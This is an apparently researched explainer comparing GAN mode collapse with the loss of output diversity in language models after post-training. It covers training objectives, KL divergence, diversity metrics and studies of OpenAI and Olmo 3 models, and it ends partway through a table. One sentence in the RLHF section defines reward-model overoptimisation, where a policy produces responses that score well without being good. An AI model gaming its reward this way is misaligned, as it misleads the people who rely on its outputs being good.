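# GAN mode collapse and the loss of output diversity in language models trained with RLHF

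## What are the two kinds of collapse, and how is diversity measured?

A generative model trains on existing data, such as images or text, and produces new examples. Two families of generative model tend to produce too little variety. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network makes samples and a second scores them, and the first often makes only a few of the kinds of output in its training data. For example, a GAN trained on handwritten digits may produce only ones and sevens. Language models lose variety during post-training, when developers tune an already trained model on demonstrations, human preferences or checked answers. The tuned model repeats itself more than the untuned one when asked for a joke twenty times.

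Researchers use the name "mode collapse" for both the GAN failure and the loss of diversity in language models. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* draws the analogy, and its examples for language models include poems that drift into rhyme against instructions and an inability to produce random numbers. The shared name does not establish that one mechanism causes both effects. A GAN's discriminator keeps learning while the generator learns, whereas a language model's reward model usually stays fixed. The analogy therefore suggests retraining the reward model on the language model's latest outputs, but it is unclear whether this would restore diversity or reduce it further.

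A mode is a distinct kind of output that a distribution gives substantial probability, such as one digit, one joke, or one way of solving a problem. GAN mode collapse occurs when a generator fails to produce kinds of output that are present in its training data, which it is supposed to match. Diversity loss is the narrowing of a language model's outputs after post-training, compared with the model before it. Developers don't want the tuned model to match the earlier one exactly, because tuning is partly meant to remove bad answers.

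### How a GAN trains

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs the probability that x came from the training data and not from G. Both networks train on a single quantity V, in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

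E is an average over real examples x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. V is high when D gives real examples a high probability and generated ones a low probability. Updates to D increase V, and updates to G decrease it.

Training alternates between k updates to D and one update to G. Each update to D uses a new batch of real examples and a new batch of generated ones, and the update to G uses new random inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Early in training, D rejects almost every generated sample, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat. For this stage, they recommended training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives it a stronger gradient.

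For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)),

where p_data and p_G are the probabilities of x under the data and under the generator. The score of an output therefore depends on how often the generator currently produces it. If G makes sevens half as often as they occur in the data, the best discriminator gives a seven a score of 2/3. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, if D reaches this optimum at every step and G can represent any distribution, small enough updates bring p_G to p_data, and D then outputs 1/2 everywhere. Real networks do not meet those conditions. The same paper already warned against training G too long without updating D, because G may then send too many values of z to the same x, which the paper called "the Helvetica scenario".

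*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) gives the now standard definition of mode collapse, in which the generator maps several different inputs z to the same output. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common and can produce a batch of images with the same colours and textures, or many views of the same dog. The tutorial also describes the generator's training as "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". The generator receives no training images and learns about the data only from the discriminator's score and its gradient, which change as the discriminator trains.

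### How RLHF trains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains one network using scores from another. It starts with a model pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains this model on example prompts with good responses. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) applied the full process to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Their summarisation data contained about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for SFT, and about 64,000 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two summaries.

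The comparisons train the reward model, a copy of the language model that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and response y. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes as widely applied in RLHF. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

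σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response that the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change this loss, because it depends only on the gaps between scores.

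Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model is now the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, a limited step at a time. The objective to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(policy‖reference).

The reference model is usually the SFT model, kept fixed. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and β sets its weight; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the penalty at every token to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, in which the policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good.

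Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise; for code, the check is a set of unit tests. Some developers keep the KL penalty in this setting and others drop it (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*).

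A checking program doesn't need to change during training. A reward model could change, though developers normally freeze it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions that developers can refine it using the updated language model and further human feedback. Adversarial refresh is closer to a GAN because it retrains the reward model during policy training, on the policy's own recent outputs.

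### Entropy and the two directions of KL

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y). Eight equally likely jokes have an entropy of 3 bits, and a single joke has zero. If one of the eight has 93% of the probability and the others have 1% each, entropy drops to about 0.56 bits, although all eight jokes are still possible.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), measures how much the distribution p differs from q, and it is not symmetric. It averages the log ratio over samples from p, so it is large when q gives very little probability to outputs that are likely under p. Forward KL, KL(target‖policy), therefore heavily penalizes a policy that misses part of the target. Reverse KL, KL(policy‖target), heavily penalizes a policy that produces outputs that are rare under the target, but it penalizes omissions only lightly.

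Goodfellow illustrates the difference by fitting one bell curve to data with two peaks. To put numbers on it, place the peaks at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1 and half the data. A wide curve can cover both peaks, or a narrow one can sit on a single peak:

| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (centre 0, standard deviation 3.16) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow (centre 3, standard deviation 1) | 8.3 | 0.69 |

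Forward KL is lower for the wide curve, even though much of that curve's probability falls in the empty valley between the peaks, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve. The narrow curve misses half the data, but this adds only log 2, or about 0.69, to its reverse KL.

Pretraining minimises the forward KL divergence, from the text data to the model. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the reverse direction, with the policy as its first argument. That alone does not show that the penalty makes the policy drop modes. The two directions conflict in the table because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks. A more flexible model could match the data distribution and bring both divergences to zero.

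### What "diversity" can mean

Kirk and colleagues separate variety among answers to one prompt from variety across prompts. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the score of the 16 responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Cross-input diversity takes one response per prompt and scores those 500 together. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question, but different answers to different questions, has no per-input diversity and plenty of cross-input diversity. In terms of entropy,

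H(output) = H(output | prompt) + I(output; prompt),

where the last term, the mutual information, is the part of the variety that the prompt accounts for. The first term on the right can shrink to nothing while the second stays large. In the summarisation experiment RLHF did cut per-input diversity much more than cross-input diversity. Yet it was the smaller, cross-input drop that Kirk and colleagues called mode collapse, meaning a pull towards one style whatever the prompt. An ordinary GAN has no prompt at all, so the closest counterpart to its collapse is the per-input loss.

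Answers can also vary in wording without varying much in meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers to write sets of answers to the same question, varying the wording in every set but the content in only some. For a question about what a latecomer had missed in the first 20 minutes, a set with varied content included "Nothing, really" and "You won't believe what happened!", while a set with similar content gave five versions of "not much". Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but a standard count of distinct phrases could not.

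That count, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs by the total number of n-grams. Long texts repeat more n-grams, so they score lower. The expectation-adjusted version, EAD, divides instead by the number of different n-grams expected from random draws. With V possible n-grams and C draws, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives that number as V·(1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C). Self-BLEU, another wording measure, scores the overlap between each output and the others, so a low value means high variety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) pairs it with a language-model classifier that judges differences in meaning.

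Most measures of diversity in meaning use sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. Sentence-BERT diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of outputs. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs, which ranges from 1 if all outputs are identical to the sample size if none are alike. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) instead assigns each generated story a semantic label and computes the entropy of the labels. To measure logical variety, researchers run a natural language inference (NLI) classifier on pairs of outputs and compare the number of contradictions with the number of entailments. The choice of measure affects the results, and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found low agreement between measures of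 form and measures of content.

If each text has one meaning, its entropy splits as H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning), so wording can grow more varied while meaning narrows. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, observed this in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each training stage. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the "Think" reasoning version, while Sentence-BERT diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The NLI measure still found more contradictions than entailments among the tuned model's stories, so even "meaning" is not one quantity. The base figures may be somewhat low, since Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. (Temperature controls how far sampling strays from the likeliest tokens.)

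*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs. A model can spread probability across synonyms at every word and still produce the same story each time, or it can be nearly certain of every token except one early choice that leads to quite different stories.

For tasks with checkable answers, many papers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n ≥ k samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

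1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Codex-S, their best model, solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 77.5% within 100. Variety helps when k is large: for one of their smaller models the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.3 per attempt, and after training it solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while pass@16 falls from 0.997 to 0.50. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in RLVR models, which did better than their base models at small k but worse at large k. Training does not always have this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*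 (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 after adding teacher guidance on the hardest problems. Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, but when Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school maths problems that the base model still got right, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

But pass@k measures coverage, and a model with exactly one method for every problem can score 100%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested reached 94–97% at pass@16, including the base model. Yet by the Vendi score, 16 final answers from the post-trained models were equivalent to only about 1.3 different answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore also tracks diff@k, the number of different answers among the samples.

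Wrong answers add variety too, so a model that stops making mistakes loses diversity on almost any measure. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure diversity both over all outputs and over correct outputs only, and a drop that persists among the correct ones is a real narrowing. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares only correct solutions, using the share of two-word sequences they do not have in common, and cautions that this measures variety in wording rather than the number of distinct lines of reasoning.

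## Why do GAN generators lose modes?

A GAN that drops modes has not reached the solution of its own game. If the discriminator is always the best one for the current generator, D* = p_data / (p_data + p_G), then V depends only on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it equals

C(G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data‖p_G).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of KL(p_data‖M) and KL(p_G‖M), where M is the equal mixture of p_data and p_G. The JSD is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so C(G) reaches its minimum of −log 4 (about −1.39) when the generator matches the data and D* is 1/2 everywhere.

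Suppose the data have two modes, A and B, each with probability 1/2, and the generator makes only A. C(G) is then about −0.95, well above the minimum. The best discriminator scores A at 1/3 and B at 1, which is a strong signal to make some Bs. Mode collapse needs an explanation because generators so often still omit modes despite this signal.

The convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that each update changes the probabilities p_G directly. For any fixed discriminator, V is linear in those probabilities, so C(G) is convex and has no local minimum in which training could get stuck. In practice, an update changes the generator's weights, which moves its samples around the space of images. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) points out that this breaks the guarantee. The average of a jagged function over p_G is linear in p_G, but it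 can have many local minima as a function of where the samples lie.

### Best responses and cycling

The discriminator does not change during an update to the generator. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed that the best generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Each generator update is therefore "a partial collapse towards a delta function", meaning a distribution concentrated on a single point. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, gave a proof. The generator's loss is an average over its outputs, and no average can beat its best member. If several outputs tie for the top score, the generator can spread over them, but it gains nothing by doing so. (A frozen reward model is also a fixed scorer, although the KL penalty changes the best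 response to it.)

Barnett also considered a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere, as it does at the game's solution. Every generator then gets the same value, −log 4, even one that always makes the same image. These outputs therefore do not prevent a good generator from collapsing. If it starts to collapse, it is penalized only after the next discriminator update.

In the two-mode example, when the generator makes only A, the best discriminator gives A a score of 1/3 and B a score of 1, so the generator's best response is to make only B. The new best discriminator reverses the scores, the generator goes back to A, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If the generator instead shifts a little probability to B before each discriminator update, the two scores approach each other and meet at 1/2 when A and B are equally common. Metz and colleagues likewise expected the outcome to depend on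 how fast each network changes relative to the other.

"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" showed a generator cycling between modes on a simple dataset of eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. A standard GAN put substantial probability on only one cluster at a time and kept rotating around the ring. A recurrent generator trained on handwritten digits cycled through digit-like blobs in the same way. A GAN can therefore visit many modes during training but produce only one when training stops.

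Goodfellow describes mode collapse in terms of the order of min and max in the GAN objective. In min over G of max over D, the discriminator responds to each candidate generator, and the solution is a generator that matches the data distribution. In max over D of min over G, the generator responds to each candidate discriminator, and its best response is to produce a single output. Gradient training updates both networks a step at a time and does not favour either order. Goodfellow thinks practitioners hope for the first but often get behaviour like the second. Writing the objective in the correct order therefore does not prevent mode collapse, as *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) also notes.

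Games much simpler than GANs cycle too. In an exercise in Goodfellow's tutorial, one player controls x and tries to minimize V = xy, while the other controls y and tries to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With infinitely small gradient steps, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With simultaneous steps of size η, the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) with each step.

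Some GANs may have no equilibrium. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) compared this to rock–paper–scissors, where every fixed move loses to another. They proved that a finite mixture of generators can come close to an equilibrium, and in their experiments, training with such mixtures improved several existing GANs.

### Adding the discriminator's response to the gradient

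Metz and colleagues tried to prevent the cycle by making the generator's gradient account for the discriminator's next moves. Their unrolled GAN simulates K discriminator updates and evaluates the generator against the result. If f is the game's value, and θ_G and θ_D are the weights of the two networks, the generator minimises

f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = f(θ_G, θ_D^K(θ_G, θ_D)),

where θ_D^K are the discriminator's weights after K simulated updates. The gradient has two terms:

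df_K/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D^K)·(dθ_D^K/dθ_G).

A standard GAN uses only ∂f/∂θ_G. The extra term measures how a change in the generator would alter the discriminator's next K updates, and how those altered updates would affect the generator's loss. If the generator moves towards a single output, the simulated discriminator lowers that output's score, so the gradient already reflects the resulting increase in the generator's loss.

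Training the discriminator for K real steps before each generator step does not have the same effect as unrolling, because the generator's gradient still lacks the extra term. If K is large enough for the discriminator to reach its optimum, ∂f/∂θ_D^K is zero, so the extra term disappears and unrolling is in principle unnecessary. But according to Goodfellow, reaching that optimum takes tens of thousands of steps, whereas ten or fewer unrolled steps help.

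A GAN with ten unrolled steps quickly spread its samples over all eight clusters in the ring and kept them there. As a control, Metz and colleagues gave the generator the unrolled discriminator but left out the extra gradient term. This worked less well than full unrolling, so the benefit did not come only from a better-trained discriminator.

They then used Stacked MNIST, which combines three random handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of one image. There are 1,000 possible combinations, and each counts as a mode. A mode was covered if it appeared at least once in 25,600 samples. The average numbers covered were:

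| Discriminator size relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten unrolling steps improved coverage at both discriminator sizes, but the generators still missed some modes. The drop in coverage with one step at the larger size is within the experiment's error. Metz and colleagues chose small networks because standard GANs of a reasonable size already covered all 1,000 modes. Doubling the discriminator's relative size without unrolling raised coverage more than ten unrolling steps did.

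Lost modes can be hard to see. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, samples from GANs with and without unrolling looked equally good. Metz and colleagues therefore took training images and, for each one, searched for the input z that brought each GAN's output closest to it. The GAN with ten unrolled steps gave the best match for 61% of the images, and the standard GAN did for under 1%.

Counting modes also fails to detect repetition within a mode, which *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) calls intra-mode collapse. For example, a generator may make every digit, but all its sevens look alike. Unrolling was less reliable against it. Metz and colleagues trained GANs on digits with random colours and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between generated and real colours. Ten unrolled steps lowered the divergence from 0.034 to 0.025 for their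 largest networks, but made no clear difference for the smallest (0.073 without unrolling, 0.075 with).

### Does the choice of divergence matter?

A rival explanation is that generators lose modes because GANs minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence behaves somewhat more like reverse KL than forward KL, and reverse KL penalises a model only lightly for omitting modes. Many researchers, including Goodfellow, once used this to explain why GAN images were sharp, because a model that skips some modes can avoid the blurry outputs between them.

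Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial gives two reasons to reject reverse KL divergence as an explanation for mode collapse. First, GANs trained to minimise an approximation of forward KL still produce few modes. Second, GANs often produce fewer modes than their networks could represent, whereas reverse KL favours covering as many as the network can. Goodfellow concluded that a defect in the training procedure causes mode collapse.

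The analysis of C(G) applies to the original generator loss, however, and most GANs use the alternative that maximises log D(G(z)), known as the non-saturating loss. There is an older claim that this loss behaves like reverse KL, and a short calculation supports it. At the optimal discriminator,

−log D* = log(p_G/p_data) − log(1 − D*).

Averaged over the generator's samples, with the discriminator fixed, the first term has the gradient of KL(p_G‖p_data), and log(1 − D*) has the gradient of 2·JSD. The generator therefore follows the gradient of

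KL(p_G‖p_data) − 2·JSD(p_data‖p_G) = 2·KL(M‖p_data),

where M is again the half-and-half mixture. This is a softened reverse KL. Dropping one of two equal modes costs 0.26 under it, compared with 0.69 under reverse KL and infinity under forward KL. But its minimum is still at p_G = p_data. The calculation explains why omissions are cheap, and leaves open why a generator that could cover both modes would drop one.

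Experiments show that the divergence does have some effect. Shen, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation*, argued that earlier tests of forward KL had used an inefficient and unstable discriminator loss. In their own method, the discriminator is the same kind of classifier for every divergence, and only the weight on each sample's gradient changes. They trained models on 25 Gaussian clusters, 12 of them rarer than the rest, and averaged over ten runs. Forward KL covered 24.9 clusters, Jensen–Shannon 24.1, reverse KL 21.8 and the non-saturating loss 20.0. (These models also learn an encoder, which maps data back to z, so they are not quite ordinary GANs.)

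The theory predicts this ordering. The risk is greatest for rare modes, because leaving out one with 1% of the data adds only about 0.01 to reverse KL, whereas it makes forward KL infinite.

The Stacked MNIST results again point to training as a cause of lost modes. The older method for forward KL covered only 466 of 1,000 modes on average, with enormous variation between runs, while an ordinary Jensen–Shannon objective covered 954. Shen and colleagues attribute the older method's weakness to poor optimisation. Their own method needed limits on the sample weights to stay stable on real images, so the version they ran on this dataset, which covered 981 modes, approximately minimises several divergences at once. These results do not cleanly test forward KL on Stacked MNIST, but one divergence gave near-complete coverage on one dataset and frequent collapse on another, depending on how it was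 optimised. Goodfellow's conclusion seems right when a generator loses many modes, but too strong when it loses only rare ones.

### Local minima from a single decision boundary

Cycling happens when the discriminator lags behind the generator. Sun and colleagues found a different problem, which remains even if the discriminator returns to its optimum every time the generator's samples move.

Their simplest case has two real points, x₁ and x₂, and two generated points. The discriminator can be any continuous function. They averaged V over all four points, which halves the values used above. The loss that the generator minimises then depends on where its points are:

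| Generated points | Original GAN loss | Relativistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on x₁, one on x₂ | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Both on x₁ | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on x₁, the other on neither | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |

Under the original loss, a generator with both points on x₁ is stuck. Moving one of them to x₂ would first raise the loss from −0.48 to −0.35, and gradient descent only moves in directions that lower the loss. The discriminator scores x₂ higher, but the generator has no sample near x₂, so it gets no gradient that leads there.

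Sun and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the discriminator using one decision boundary for all generated samples. Suppose the real data include two points, x₁ and x₂, and the generated samples start near x₁, on the fake side of the boundary. The generator moves them just across it, and the discriminator then shifts the boundary to separate them from x₁ again. This cycle repeats, and the samples stay near x₁ without reaching x₂.

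They considered n distinct real points and n generated ones, and proved that an arrangement is a local minimum whenever every generated point lies on a real one and at least two generated points coincide. There are nⁿ − n! such arrangements, or almost 10 billion for n = 10. The result also covers two other common losses, hinge and least-squares.

The relativistic loss in the table avoids these minima by scoring each generated sample relative to a real one. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, introduced the idea for another reason. In a standard GAN, a generator update raises the scores of generated samples but leaves those of real samples alone, so the discriminator can end up rating everything as real even though half of each batch is fake. If training directly minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, real scores would fall towards 1/2 as generated scores rose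 towards it. Jolicoeur-Martineau's discriminator instead estimates the probability that a real sample x is more realistic than a generated sample y:

σ(C(x) − C(y)),

where C is the network's raw score. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models.

In the two-point case, Sun and colleagues pair x₁ with one generated point and x₂ with the other. If both generated points are on x₁, the first pair consists of identical points, so its score difference is zero. The discriminator can already separate the second pair perfectly. Moving the second generated point away from x₁ therefore doesn't change the loss until the point reaches x₂, where the loss falls. They proved that, for any number of points, every arrangement has a path to a perfect match along which the loss never rises.

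A path that never rises can still be flat, and gradient descent need not find it. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, proved that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge. They added two gradient penalties:

R₁ = (γ/2)·E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real samples,
R₂ = (γ/2)·E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over generated samples.

∇D(x) is the slope of the discriminator's score as the image x changes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the generator matches the data, any remaining slope would push it away again, so the penalties flatten the discriminator there. Huang and colleagues proved that either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution.

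On Stacked MNIST, the relativistic loss with both penalties covered all 1,000 modes, and the reverse KL from the generated to the real distribution of digit combinations was 0.078. The original GAN loss with the same penalties covered 693 modes and had a KL of 0.927. A mode counts as covered even if it is extremely rare in the generated samples, but a KL of 0.078 means that the 1,000 combinations were also close to equally common.

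With R₁ alone, training diverged under both losses, and for the relativistic loss, no value of γ from 0.1 to 100 prevented this. The proof covers only training already near its solution. Early in training, a penalty on real samples does little to control the discriminator's slope on generated ones. Recovering the missing modes required both the penalties, which made training stable, and the pairing, which then recovered the modes.

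This is good evidence for the account of Sun and colleagues, since only the loss differed between the two stable runs, but the networks were small and the dataset was artificial. On photographs of faces, replacing the loss in a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, improved the Fréchet inception distance only from 12.46 to 11.65. This measure compares statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. Changing the network's architecture as well reduced the distance to 7.05 in the full model, which Huang and colleagues named R3GAN.

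### Discriminators with limited capacity

In the cases discussed so far, the discriminator's best response always exposes a missing mode. A real discriminator has a limited number of weights, so it may be unable to detect a missing mode.

Arora and colleagues studied what they called the neural net distance between real and generated data. In its simplest version, this is the largest difference, over all discriminators D in a set of neural networks of limited size, between D's average score on real data and its average score on generated data. They showed that this distance can be near zero even when the two distributions are very different.

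A generator could memorise m training images and produce each equally often. For any one discriminator, the average score over a large random sample of the data is close to the average over all the data. Arora and colleagues proved that this holds for every discriminator in F at once, to within an error ε, if m is somewhat larger than p/ε², where p is the number of weights. No discriminator in F can then give the memorised images and the full distribution average scores that differ by more than ε, however many modes the data have and however long the discriminator is trained.

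A generator can lose modes without storing training images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a generator that uses part of z to select one of a limited number of outputs. If the network is large enough, a single generator can do this and pass every test that discriminators in the class can apply. A GAN can therefore approximately solve the game it is trained on and still lack diversity.

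The theorem shows how many distinct images are enough to fool the discriminator, but not whether far fewer would also be enough. For a discriminator with 25 million weights, about the size that Huang and colleagues used for faces, p/ε² is 2.5 billion images at ε = 0.1. A generator that produces billions of distinct images would hardly seem collapsed, so the theorem alone cannot explain why a GAN misses 307 of 1,000 digit combinations.

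Some experimental evidence links diversity to the discriminator's capacity. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports a test of discriminators of eight sizes, with all other settings unchanged, and estimates diversity from how many samples it takes to find duplicates. With the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. A generator choosing evenly among about 115,000 images would produce a duplicate in about half of such batches. Diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. The paper calls this a crude first test. A larger discriminator may also be easier to train, so the trend does not isolate the effect that Arora and colleagues proved possible.

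The same uncertainty applies to the increase from 31 to 628 modes that Metz and colleagues saw when they doubled their discriminator's relative size. They found that unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small, and suggested that unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity. A discriminator can also detect low diversity if it receives statistics from a whole batch of samples.

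## How much diversity do language models lose, and at which stage?

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as janus, applied the GAN term to text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, the model replied each time, in almost the same words, that there is no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens more than 99% probability. The untuned GPT-3 model, davinci, gave varied answers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

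This did not look like a simple drop in sampling temperature. At temperature 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense before other sensible answers appeared. When janus rewrote the second sentence of one answer to call people who believe in bugs naive, the model still ended with exactly the same sentence.

In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and janus corrected the post. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

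A follow-up post from the company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not favour 97 on the original prompt. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the untuned model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones. The post suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

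Commenters disputed this result. One reported that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002, and argued that next-token entropy can miss this kind of repetition. For example, a GPT model trained too heavily for positive sentiment ended every story with a wedding party. Both posts relied on a handful of prompts, and OpenAI had published few training details. Still, the episode shows that a model can lose much of its output diversity without RLHF.

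### Early controlled studies

Kirk and colleagues compared models whose training they could describe. The large drop in per-input diversity from SFT to RLHF appeared in wording and sentence embeddings, but not in the NLI measure of logical variety. They found the same pattern in five sizes of OPT, another family of models. In initial tests on models tuned to follow general instructions, however, they saw no meaningful loss. They suspected that their measures were the reason, because the measures suit short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

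They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This uses the same reward model but doesn't change the language model's weights. Across prompts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, while the RLHF summaries were less varied. The reward model's preferences alone therefore do not explain the loss across prompts. Best-of-16 selects only mildly, however. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, and RLHF may have optimised the reward much harder.

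Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β lowered both the quality of the summaries and the diversity of answers to a single prompt. They had expected that it might preserve diversity by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model.

Their comparison starts from the SFT model, so it cannot show how much diversity SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) measured diversity in a series of models after each step of the pipeline. It found that SFT and reward-based training affect next-token variety and output variety in different ways. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the paper attributes the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step.

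Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, looked for repetition across prompts in 4,374 stories. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story for each of 1,458 prompts, which varied the type of story, the intended reader, and the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. When a topic-analysis program grouped stories with similar vocabulary, there were many more recurring topics in the stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, than in those from the two older models. Names such as Amara recurred regardless of the kind of author the prompt requested.

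Hamilton compared gpt-3.5-turbo's repetition to a GAN becoming more repetitive as training continues, and suspected that OpenAI had aligned the model too strongly. The study does not show which training stage was responsible. The two older models did not show the same repetition, although one had only instruction tuning and the other, text-davinci-003, also had RLHF. OpenAI had tuned gpt-3.5-turbo further for conversation, and Hamilton did not test a base model.

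### Losses at each training stage

Karouzos and colleagues made a more precise comparison by testing 13 published Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Two lineages, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR without a KL penalty. DPO trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

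The table gives the change in Sentence-BERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

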